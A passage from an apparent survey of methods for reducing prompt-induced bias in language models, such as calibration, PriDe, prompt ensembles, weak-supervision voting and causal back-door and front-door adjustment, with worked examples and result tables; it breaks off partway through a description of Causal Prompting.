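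Batch calibration instead assumes that the average log evidence in the batch is equal for all labels. By the equation for p(l | x), a label's average log probability includes this evidence as well as the log of the bias, so subtracting the average removes both. A batch with many more positive than negative reviews breaks the assumption, and so might a balanced batch in which the positive reviews are effusive and the negative ones are mild.

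Labelled data can be used to learn how much of the average to subtract. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the average by a factor between −5 and 5, which they chose using 128 labelled examples. Compared with subtracting the whole average, this raised mean accuracy on PaLM 2-S only from 74.3% to 75.3%, so subtracting all of it was usually close to the best choice.

Demonstrations can serve as the real inputs too, and they come with labels. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, take each demonstration out of the prompt in turn and ask the model to classify it using the others. Without this step the model could copy the answer from the prompt. They average the probabilities within each label first and then across labels:

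$$\hat{p}(l) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c \in Y} \Big(\text{mean of } p(l \mid x_i, \text{prompt without } i) \text{ over demonstrations } i \text{ with label } c\Big)$$

Y is the set of labels. With three positive demonstrations and one negative, each label counts for half of the estimate, so the demonstrations don't need to be balanced. The method assumes that removing a demonstration leaves the bias roughly unchanged, which is unlikely in very short prompts. It worked best with eight or 16 demonstrations.

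Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, uses the batch-calibration formula but takes the average over a separate set of labelled questions in which each answer is correct equally often, so an uneven mix of questions can't distort the estimate. In their tests, 100 labelled questions gave stable results.

### Separating letters from options

In multiple-choice questions, one can balance the inputs without labels by moving the options around. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option beside it. They also assume that reordering the options changes neither factor. Their method, PriDe, asks the same question n times, rotating its n options so that each appears once beside each letter. The preference for letter d is then

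$$\text{prior}(d) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P(d \mid \text{order } I)\Big)$$

Over all the rotations, each letter is paired with each option once, so the options contribute equally to every letter's average and their effect cancels out. Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. With X beside A, the model gives A 70% and B 30%. With Y beside A, it gives A 60% and B 40%. The model favors A both times, so its preferred option changes with the order. The formula gives A a prior of 65% and B a prior of 35%. Dividing each letter's probability by its prior, then rescaling so the results sum to 100%, gives X about 55% in both orders.

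Rotating the options of every question multiplies the number of runs by n, the number of options. PriDe rotates only a sample of questions, averages the letter priors it estimates from them, and uses that average to correct the remaining answers. With four options and a 5% sample, the three extra runs per sampled question add 15% to the total number of runs. The method needs neither a placeholder nor labels, and it isn't affected if the benchmark puts the right answer beside C too often. It needs the letter preference to be similar across questions. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to the model's original second choice.

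### Subtracting vectors inside the model

The vector subtraction with which Xu and colleagues corrected BERT's answer about the Albanians works one step before the probabilities. If v_x is the model's last vector for the full question and v_0 the one for the empty template, the logits become

$$u_l = e_l \cdot (v_x - v_0) = e_l \cdot v_x - e_l \cdot v_0$$

where e_l is the final layer's set of weights for answer l. If the final layer only multiplies by these weights, each corrected logit is the ordinary logit minus the logit for the empty template. The softmax turns that subtraction into a division of probabilities, so the answer is the same as with contextual calibration. Some models also add a constant for each word, which makes the two slightly different.

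The method therefore keeps all three premises. Xu and colleagues think its advantage is the corrected vector, which could be useful for other purposes, such as comparing the meanings of sentences. With the handwritten templates, the method raised BERT-base's accuracy from 20.0% to 24.2% on WIKI-UNI, the set of factual questions with balanced answers.

### A comparison on one model

Bhatt and Ivanova compared three of the methods on ten balanced datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, using an instruction and two demonstrations. The table shows the base model's accuracy before correction, in per cent, and the change after correction, in percentage points. ARITH, bAbI, COMPS and EWoK consist of yes-or-no questions. SNLI and MNLI have three possible answers, and the MMLU groups have four.

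| Dataset | Before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| COMPS | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| EWoK | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| SNLI | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU social science | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
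| MMLU science and technology | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU other | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

All three methods helped on yes-or-no questions, where the base model had leaned heavily towards "No". On MMLU there was little bias to remove, and contextual calibration added some. In the humanities group, the total variation distance between the model's answers and an even spread rose from 0.125 to 0.534, which means more than half of the answers would have had to change to make the spread even. This is probably because a multiple-choice question with "N/A" for its content has no options, so the letter a model prefers there may have little to do with its preferences on real questions.

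Batch calibration and RBCorr performed about equally well. They use the same formula, and the main difference is that RBCorr uses labels to balance the inputs it averages over. All ten datasets were already balanced, so the comparison was unlikely to show much benefit from those labels.

The instruction-tuned version gained much less. Its largest improvement was 5.8 points, on ARITH with RBCorr. On the four MMLU groups, batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy by at most half a point, and even contextual calibration lowered it by no more than 1.7 points.

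Bhatt and Ivanova also compared their RBCorr results with published PriDe results on MMLU for four Llama 2 models. RBCorr reduced the unevenness between answer letters more on two of the models, and PriDe reduced it more on the other two. RBCorr needs labelled questions and PriDe needs extra runs, so the choice may depend on which is easier to get.

### Instruction-tuned models in wider tests

The small gains on one instruction-tuned model agree with a broader study by Reif and Schwartz, which tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Contextual calibration gave little or no gain on average and made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped mostly when there were few demonstrations, and largely failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more. They suspect that the placeholders and strings of random words used for calibration differ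 too much from the tidy inputs used in instruction tuning.

Their own method, which classifies the demonstrations, gave more accurate and less biased results with eight or 16 demonstrations. It came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning the model on 16 examples of each task, with far less computation. But considerable bias remained, as models were still much more accurate on some classes than on others.

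Calibration also brought little benefit in a study of computer logs. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, decide whether short extracts from system logs showed a fault, as half of the extracts did. They counted a combination of model, dataset and prompt style as lopsided if it reported a fault in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of cases. With the models' raw probabilities, 11 of the 24 combinations were lopsided, compared with ten after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration.

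Answers can remain lopsided after batch calibration because the method equalises the labels' average scores, not the number of answers each label receives, and a few extracts with extreme scores can pull the average far from the rest. No combination was lopsided when the prompt included three similar past incidents with their correct labels. Patel and colleagues conclude that a fixed preference for one label doesn't explain the imbalance. But the retrieved incidents also added new information about each case, so the improvement doesn't show what had caused the imbalance.

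### How constant the bias is

If a bias were the same for every input, a correction estimated on one dataset should work on another with the same answer options. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether corrections transfer between datasets and between models, as well as between prompt formats, and in each case required a correction to keep 80% of its benefit.

| What changed between estimating and correcting | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
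|---|---|---|
| Dataset, same number of options | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points |
| Model, same family | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points |

Contextual calibration measures the bias afresh for each prompt, so the failures across models and prompts are no objection to it. The failures across datasets are a problem for the method, because only the questions changed while the model and prompt format stayed fixed. The constant b in the equation must therefore depend on the kind of input. Within one dataset, though, a single constant was enough to add 29 points on bAbI, so similar questions can share a large part of the bias.

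Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic about transferring corrections for letter preferences. They estimated priors on 5% of the questions in one field and applied them to another, using four groups of MMLU subjects and the ARC science questions. The corrections still reduced the bias, but accuracy fell slightly when the fields were far apart. The difference from Bhatt and Ivanova's result may come from the rotation, which cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves mainly the preference for letters. RBCorr's averages also include whatever the questions in a dataset have in common. Zheng and colleagues also didn't require a transfer to keep 80% of the gain. They still advise re-estimating the prior when the subject changes.

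The bias can vary even within a dataset. Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest tenth of the inputs from 24 datasets and calibrated the model's predictions on them with random texts of different lengths. Calibration worked better when the random texts were similar in length to the inputs. A single correction constant for a dataset with inputs of mixed length may therefore overcorrect some inputs and undercorrect others.

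### When some answers are more common

All these methods treat the labels as equally likely in the end, even those that estimate the bias from balanced examples. If 80% of the reviews in some collection are positive, a model is right to lean towards "Positive" when the evidence is weak. Bayes' rule says how to put this back. If e(l, x) measures how much more likely the input is under one label than another, one multiplies each score by the label's true frequency π(l):

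$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_l \frac{p(l \mid x)}{b(l)}\; \pi(l)$$

The lukewarm review had scores of 0.97 for Positive and 1.05 for Negative. Multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2, they become 0.78 and 0.21, and the review is Positive again, with a probability of 79%. This requires the label frequencies, which someone with a new task and no labelled data usually doesn't know.

Uneven labels also distort batch calibration's estimate of the bias. Suppose an unbiased model's log odds for Positive are 2 on a typical positive review and −2 on a typical negative one. In a batch with 80% positive reviews, the average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting this average leaves typical reviews on the right side of zero, but a mildly positive review with log odds of 1 falls to −0.2 and is misclassified as Negative.

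Xu and colleagues found that their correction helped only when the answers were evenly distributed. It improved accuracy on the balanced WIKI-UNI dataset with every model and type of template, by 3.9 points on average for BERT-base. It always lowered accuracy on the unbalanced datasets, by as much as 16.7 points for OptiPrompt's tuned vectors on LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without the facts that are easy to guess from a name.

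They regard the drops as the removal of undeserved credit, which is reasonable when testing what a model knows. But the same drop is a real loss for someone who wants the best guess about a musician's genre in data where over 70% of the answers are "Jazz".

Xu and colleagues also removed every question whose answer was among the 32 that the template favoured most. The correction then improved accuracy on LAMA by up to 10.8 points. But on the remaining questions, lowering the scores of the favoured answers can't make a right answer wrong, so a gain was almost guaranteed. The improvement on WIKI-UNI is better evidence that the correction helps a model retrieve facts.

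### Long and reasoned answers

Calibration is easiest when one token determines the answer. When GPT-3 had to write out a name or a date, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because the model's choice of that token nearly determined the rest. This assumption works for a short answer such as "american airlines" but would be a poor one for a paragraph.

Holtzman and colleagues' score covers whole phrases but needs a list of options to compare. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) extends it to text that the model generates. The model updates a record of what a user has asked for in a conversation, and many strings can describe the same update. The output must follow a fixed structure, so it is still far from free writing.

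Calibration is harder for models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes its final letter, its reasoning has usually determined the answer, and the letter may have a probability of 0.999. If there were two letters and the content-free input gave the chosen one 61.8% and the other 38.2%, calibration would lower this probability to 0.998 and leave the answer unchanged. A preference for the first option could still have affected the reasoning, for instance by leading the model to examine that option first and stop there, and adjusting the final token's probability can't undo that. A content-free question doesn't help either, since the model would probably reason about the missing question.

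When a company's interface doesn't provide probabilities, one can estimate them by sampling many answers, though Bhatt and Ivanova expect this to be less precise. Zheng and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers and treating each option's share as its probability. The same approach could measure a reasoning model's letter preference, but with four options it would take 400 complete chains of reasoning for every question in the sample.

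## Averaging and voting over several prompts

Calibration corrects the scores from a single prompt. Another way to reduce bias is to ask the same question with several prompts and combine the answers, in the hope that one prompt's bias towards "Positive" offsets another's bias towards "Negative".

### What a prompt ensemble averages

If q_t(l | x) is the probability of label l for input x under template t, a prompt ensemble gives the label the probability

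$$\bar{q}(l \mid x) = \sum_t w(t)\, q_t(l \mid x), \qquad \sum_t w(t) = 1$$

The user has to choose the weights w(t), which form a probability distribution over templates. Usually a handful of templates get equal weights and all others get zero. A majority vote replaces each q_t with 1 for the template's top label and 0 for the rest before averaging. Some methods average log probabilities instead, so a single prompt that makes an answer very unlikely can nearly rule it out.

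Averaging does not remove bias by itself. Suppose, as in the argument for calibration, that a label's probability is the evidence e multiplied by the prompt's bias b, and that the evidence is the same under every template. The average log probability over N templates is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_t(l \mid x) = \log e(l, x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log b_t(l) + \text{a term that is equal for all labels}$$

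The ensemble therefore keeps the average bias of its prompts. If three templates give "Positive" 62%, 55% and 40% on an empty input, the average is about 52%, but if they give 62%, 60% and 65%, it is about 62%.

Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning from one prompt, rather than using several prompts, and takes the most common final answer. This reduces the randomness from sampling but leaves the prompt's bias in place. If a model with a sentiment prompt assigns "Positive" a 60% probability for a lukewarm review, about 60 of 100 samples will be "Positive", and the vote will return the label that was already more probable.

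### When a vote helps

Suppose three prompts are each right on 70% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right when all three prompts are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A majority vote over three prompts that are each 70% accurate reaches 78.4% accuracy if their errors are independent. But if all three lean towards "Positive" and fail on the same negative reviews, they always vote together and accuracy stays at 70%.

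Errors can also overlap in a way that makes the vote less accurate than a single prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on three imaginary datasets where the average prompt is right 70% of the time.

| Which prompts get which questions right | One prompt | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of prompts get each question right | 70 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Every prompt gets the same 70% of questions right | 70 | 70 | 70 |
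| Every prompt gets half the questions right, and 40% of prompts get each of the others right | 70 | 67.6 | 50 |

Voting over several prompts selects the answer that most of them give. This overrides wrong answers when most prompts are right, but it also overrides correct answers when most are wrong, so its value depends on how many questions there are of each kind.

### Averaging templates

Schick and Schütze's results with ten labelled reviews came from an ensemble. Schick and Schütze fine-tuned a separate model for each template and averaged the models' scores for each label, before the softmax:

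$$s(l \mid x) = \frac{\sum_t w(t)\, s_t(l \mid x)}{\sum_t w(t)}$$

They tried equal weights and weights based on each template's accuracy on the training examples before fine-tuning, and found no clear difference. They then used the ensemble to label a large set of unlabelled texts and trained a single ordinary classifier on those labels, a step called distillation. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on ten examples.

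| | Restaurant reviews | News topics | Question topics | Inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst template | 39.6 | 82.1 | 50.2 | 36.4 |
| Best template | 52.4 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| Ensemble | 51.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 40.6 |
| Ensemble after distillation | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |

The ensemble roughly matched the best template without anyone having to identify that template, which ten examples are too few to do reliably. Some of the gain may have come from averaging over training runs, because the ensemble included three fine-tuned models per template.

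LPAQA combines the predictions of several prompts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected up to 40 templates for each kind of fact by mining Wikipedia sentences and by translating templates into German and back. They then either averaged the log probabilities from the templates that did best on training facts or learned a weight for each template. On LAMA, BERT-base scored 31.1% with handwritten templates and 31.6% with the best single template from a pool of mined and handwritten ones. Averaging the top three templates gave 35.9%, averaging the top five gave 35.1%, and learning weights gave 39.6%.

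At least one template in the pool produced the right answer in 52.6% of cases, so the combination missed many facts that some template could retrieve. The gain from learned weights shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8 when every distinct answer counted equally, so part of the gain probably came from favouring common answers, as with the tuned prompts that exploited LAMA's uneven distribution of answers.

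### Ask Me Anything

Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, began with a simple vote that did little. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, five prompts for each of two tasks about whether a text supports a statement. The prompts differed only in their demonstrations. Compared with the average prompt, the vote was 2.2 points better on one task (CB) and 2 points worse on the other (RTE). They blamed both the prompts and the voting, and their method changes both:

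1. A question prompt shows the model how to turn statements into questions. From "John went to the park", it might write "Did John go to the park?"
2. An answer prompt gives the model this question together with the passage, and the model answers in its own words.
3. If the answer is not a valid label, another prompt maps it to one. For example, "journal" becomes "written work".
4. The program repeats this with three to six pairs of question and answer prompts, called chains, which differ in their demonstrations and in the style of question.
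5. From the chains' answers to unlabelled inputs, it estimates how accurate each chain is and which chains tend to make the same mistakes.
6. It combines the votes with these estimates and picks the most probable label.

The question format matters because instructions such as "Output True or False" were rare in GPT-J's pre-training text. In a sample of that text, open questions were about a thousand times as common. Rewriting three tasks as open questions or fill-in-the-blank prompts raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 41.7% to 71.5%.

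The fifth step is called weak supervision, and it may seem odd that anyone can estimate accuracy without labels. It is easiest to see with two labels and three chains whose errors are independent. Give each chain a score a = 2 × accuracy − 1, and let c₁₂ be how much more often chains 1 and 2 agree than disagree, as a share of all inputs. If each chain is equally accurate on both labels, then c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and so

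$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose chains 1 and 2 agree on 66% of inputs, chains 1 and 3 on 58%, and chains 2 and 3 on 54%, so that c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then a₁ is 0.8, and chain 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for chain 2 and 60% for chain 3. A majority vote of the three would be right 83.4% of the time, less often than chain 1 alone. The best weights give chain 1 more weight than the other two combined, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

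The calculation treats agreement between chains as evidence of accuracy. Two chains with the same bias also agree often, so the method must estimate the dependence between chains too, to avoid overrating their accuracy. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal a bias that all the chains share.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the 20 benchmarks. GPT-J's ordinary prompt had three demonstrations, while the published GPT-3 scores on these tasks came from prompts with 8 to 64.

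| Benchmark | GPT-J, ordinary prompt | GPT-J, average chain | GPT-J, chains combined | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 25.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| RTE | 58.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| Film reviews | 64.9 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 66.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 77.5 |
| Natural Questions (recall of facts) | 13.7 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 29.9 |

GPT-J matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on 15 of the 20 benchmarks, but this result isn't mainly evidence for ensembles. On CB and the film reviews, the new question format produced nearly all of the gain, and combining the chains added about a point, but on RTE combining them added 13 points. Weak supervision was up to 8.7 points better than a majority vote over the same chains, and never more than one point worse. With the instruction-tuned model T0 and ten public templates, a majority vote lowered RTE accuracy from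 64.6% to 60.6%, while weak supervision raised it to 69.7%.

### Reordering options and demonstrations

Paraphrases may or may not have opposite biases, but the options of a multiple-choice question can be reordered so that a preference for certain letters cancels out. If each option appears once beside each letter, every option gets the same total benefit from the letters. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compares several sets of orders. Using every possible order takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Rotating the options takes one run per option, and pairing the original order with its reverse takes two runs.

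Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small models on 1,200 questions, rotating the answer options. Averaging over all four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. Adding the second rotation gave more than half of the gain. Accuracy was similar whether they averaged probabilities, averaged log probabilities or took a vote. Averaging also made the smaller model less overconfident. Its mean probability for the chosen answer fell from 68% to 58%, close to its new accuracy.

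Khan and colleagues repeated the procedure with the options in reverse order, again using all four rotations. The two averages still disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, so the models responded to which option followed which as well as to the letters.

Ok and colleagues used only two orders on their open models, multiplying each option's probabilities in the original and reversed orders. With four options, reversal moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C. This cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. On questions with at least three options, the method raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for PriDe, which divides out an estimated letter preference. It also cut by about a third the number of questions whose answer changed with the order,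 while PriDe barely reduced it.

However, the share of questions on which the models chose the same wrong option under every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. In nine out of ten of these new cases, that option had already been the models' most frequent choice. As in the third row of the imaginary datasets, combining the orders also made the models' usual wrong answers more consistent. Applying PriDe before the reversal kept the gain in accuracy and further reduced the effect of the correct answer's position, but did not prevent the additional consistent errors.

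Four demonstrations can also be arranged in 24 different orders. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) tried all 24 and found that accuracy still varied a lot between orders after calibration, which suggests that a constant bias was not the only cause. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) instead splits the demonstrations into groups, runs the model once with each group and combines the predictions. This also allows more demonstrations than would fit in one prompt.

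### Do the errors cancel?

Arora and colleagues measured the overlap between two prompts' errors by dividing the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap averaged 0.42 for prompts with different demonstrations and 0.40 for prompts with different templates. They note that two prompts that are each 60% accurate and make independent errors would score 0.25. If the prompts were that accurate, an overlap of about 0.4 would imply a correlation of about 0.3 between their errors.

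Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for what correlation costs. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, five prompts are worth 2.3 and no number of prompts is worth more than 3.3. The formula describes how noisy the vote is, so it can't show whether the majority is right.

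The overlap may overstate the correlation, since inaccurate prompts share some errors by chance. The prompts in Arora and colleagues' simple vote were right about 37% of the time on CB and 57% on RTE. At those rates, even independent errors would give overlaps of 0.46 and 0.28. Better evidence of correlated errors is that estimating which prompt chains depended on each other improved accuracy on nine of the 20 benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average.

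On newer models, the clearest benefit of voting is consistency. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to label texts with up to ten paraphrased prompts and took the majority vote. The average agreement score rose to 0.95 with ten prompts, though each added prompt helped less. According to the paper, voting does not necessarily make the labels more correct.

Nitarach tested whether varying the prompt improves voting by a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which attempted each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems eight times. With a single prompt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three mixtures of prompts that suggested strategies such as working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes results worse, but all three scores are within one standard deviation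 of the single-prompt average. Random sampling already varied the reasoning, and the alternative prompts scored between 36 and 39 when used alone. Because the prompts also gave different advice, the experiment provides little evidence about spurious features.

Voting across models fails when the models share mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A single model's errors under different prompts would presumably correlate even more strongly, though neither study tested that.

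### Cost, and choosing one prompt instead

An ensemble of five prompts takes five runs for every question. Sadrieh points out that it also leaves the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns when someone goes back to one prompt. Distillation moves the extra computation into training. Khan and colleagues offset the extra runs by storing the model's weights with 6 bits each instead of 16. In a simulation, this cut the data read per run to 39% of the original amount without lowering accuracy. Two runs with different option orders then read less data in total than one run at full precision, and scored three to four points higher.

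Choosing the best prompt on labelled examples adds no computation when the model is used later. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022), picking the best of 24 demonstration orders on 100 labelled examples raised GPT-2's accuracy by 8.1% on average. Xie and colleagues found, across 132,000 prompt variants, that the prompts with the best results also varied least, which supports choosing a single prompt. The lower variation may partly be a ceiling effect, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. But selection can favour a prompt that relies on a shortcut, and a prompt that suits one question may fail on another.

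Without labels, it is hard to know which prompts to include in the set. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts that ask models to grade other models' answers. It coded the prompts on six features of wording and found that none consistently raised agreement between the models. Equal weights avoid favouring any one prompt, but the choice of prompts still determines which biases enter the average. Some researchers justify the average as a causal adjustment, which makes the choice of distribution over prompts a substantive assumption.

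### Reporting a range of scores

An ensemble's score poorly reflects how a model will perform for people who each write one prompt. Sclar and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the range of scores over a sample of plausible formats. Exploring 320 formats with their FormatSpread method cost less than $10 per task on average for GPT-3.5. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a related proposal to report the maximum, the average and a score that combines them.

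The average score across prompts estimates how well an arbitrary prompt will perform, and the maximum estimates what careful tuning might achieve. The minimum matters most to someone whose software will run with an untested template. An evaluation that reports the maximum and minimum also has to give the number of prompts, since both depend on it.

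## What causal models of prompting assume about confounders

Some researchers justify averaging over prompts with a causal argument. They treat the language patterns a model learned in pre-training as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other, and use formulas from causal inference to remove its influence. The formulas are sound, but each works only if the researchers' causal diagram places the confounder correctly.

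### Causes, correlations and the do-operator

Suppose a company searches its chatbot's records and finds that answers are right more often when the user's prompt contains a solved example. The example may help. But experienced users may include examples more often and also ask clearer questions, and then the correlation would appear even if examples did nothing. A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, so this explanation looks like this:

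$$\text{example} \leftarrow \text{experience} \rightarrow \text{right answer}$$

Suppose half the users are experienced and get right answers 80% of the time, while novices get them 50% of the time, whether or not they include an example in the prompt. If 90% of experienced users and 20% of novices include one, 74.5% of answers are right with an example and 53.3% without. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the difference in experience.

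The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(right | example) is the share of right answers among prompts that happened to have an example. P(right | do(example)) is the share there would be if someone added an example to every prompt, whoever wrote it. This removes every arrow into "example", because the writer's experience no longer affects which prompts have one. A randomised experiment measures P(right | do(example)) directly.

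Without an experiment, one has to deal with back-door paths, which connect the cause and the effect but begin with an arrow pointing into the cause. The path through experience is one. Such a path creates a correlation that is not an effect of the cause, and comparing only users with equal experience blocks it. If a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y and contains no effects of X, then

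$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

For the chatbot, this gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% both with and without an example, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The weights P(z) are each group's share of all users, not its share of those who included an example.

A path needs no blocking if two of its arrows meet at a variable, as in X → C ← Y. Such a path carries no correlation unless someone holds C fixed or selects cases by their value of C.

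### Comparing models through prompts

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, drew a causal graph for tests of factual knowledge such as LAMA. The cause is the choice of model and the effect is its score on one kind of fact. Language habits influence the text on which developers train a model, and they also influence how a researcher words a prompt. The graph has 11 variables and three back-door paths from model to score, each with its own bias. Without some of the intermediate steps, the paths are:

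| Bias | Back-door path |
|---|---|
| Prompt preference | model ← training text ← language habits → prompt → score |
| Instance verbalization | model ← training text ← language habits → names in the test questions → score |
| Sample disparity | model ← training text ← sources of the text → facts in the test → score |

To show prompt preference, they wrote at least five prompts with the same meaning for each of 32 relations in LAMA. On the relation about which languages people speak, BERT-large scored 3.90% with one prompt and 65.44% with another. The best and worst prompts were over 10 percentage points apart on more than 70% of the relations, a larger gap than most of those between models. The ranking of the four models changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations.

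Names had a similar effect. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of the U.S. but Chicago as the capital of America. In each of the four models, fewer than 40% of predictions on average stayed the same when the researchers used a different name for the same subject.

To test sample disparity, they trained BERT and GPT-2 further on 99,000 sentences that mixed web text with Wikipedia passages from LAMA. As the Wikipedia share rose from 0 to 100%, BERT-large's score rose from 33.1% to 42.5% and GPT-2 medium's from 22.1% to 33.1%. BERT-large's lead was 16.5 points before this training and 9.4 points after training on only the Wikipedia passages. Whether to call this a bias depends on the purpose of the test, because a model trained on more of Wikipedia learns more facts but doesn't have a better architecture as a result.

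It is also doubtful that prompt preference is a confounder. In this kind of test, the researcher gives every model the same prompts, so the prompt can't correlate with the model. The experiments show an interaction, in which a prompt that suits BERT may not suit GPT-2. Confounding would arise if someone compared scores from different studies, each using a prompt chosen to suit its own model.

### Which prompts count, and how much

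To block all three paths, Cao and colleagues apply the back-door formula to the prompt p and the names x:

$$P(E \mid do(M=m), R=r) = \sum_{p,\,x} P(p, x)\; P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

Nobody can list every valid prompt, so for the adjustment the researchers sampled some and weighted them equally. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. The most common full ranking of the models appeared in 25.5% of the sets with LAMA's own prompts, 5.5% with a random prompt and name each time, and 68.5% after the adjustment.

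This is a large gain in stability, but it says little about confounders. An average over several prompts varies less than a score from one prompt, so the rankings would settle down even if the graph were wrong. Nor does a stable ranking have to be the right one, because it depends on the weights P(p, x). Suppose two models have these scores on two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
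|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| Model B | 50 | 56 | 53 | 51.2 |

Equal weights favour B, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 favour A. The models tie when prompt 1 has a weight of about 62%. The right weights depend on which prompts people will use, so they can't be determined from the data. Cao and colleagues describe equal weights as a choice made without loss of generality, but here this choice determines which model wins. They present their method as a tool for debiasing under stated assumptions, not as the only correct test.

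### Reasoning as a front door

In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead treat the prompt X as the cause and the model's answer A as the effect. They add a hidden confounder U, which represents the spurious associations a model learned in training, and draw arrows from U to both X and A. U can't be measured, so they can't use the back-door formula.

Some causal models of prompting use front-door adjustment, which relies on a variable between cause and effect. In the usual textbook example, a gene might lead people to smoke and also give them cancer. But suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. One can then estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and combine them to get the effect of smoking on cancer without observing the gene.

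In Causal Prompting, the chain of thought R, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, takes the place of tar. Three conditions must hold:

- All of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning.
- No open back-door path connects the prompt and the reasoning.
- Holding the prompt fixed blocks every back-door path between the reasoning and the answer.

The formula then follows in three steps:

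1. The prompt acts only through the reasoning, so P(A | do(x)) is the sum over r of P(r | do(x)) × P(A | do(r)).
2. The only back-door path from prompt to reasoning is X ← U → A ← R. Two arrows meet at A, so the path is closed and P(r | do(x)) equals P(r | x).
3. The back-door path from reasoning to answer is R ← X ← U → A. The prompt blocks it, so the back-door formula gives P(A | do(r)) as an average over prompts.

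Together, these give

$$P(A \mid do(x)) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x')\, P(A \mid r, x')$$

The inner sum runs over all prompts x', not only the one in use, so it measures how a piece of reasoning affects the answer, regardless of the prompt that came before it.

### How Causal Prompting estimates the formula

No one can list all chains of thought or all prompts, so Zhang and colleagues approximate both sums:

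1. The model answers the prompt 40 times and writes a chain of thought each time.
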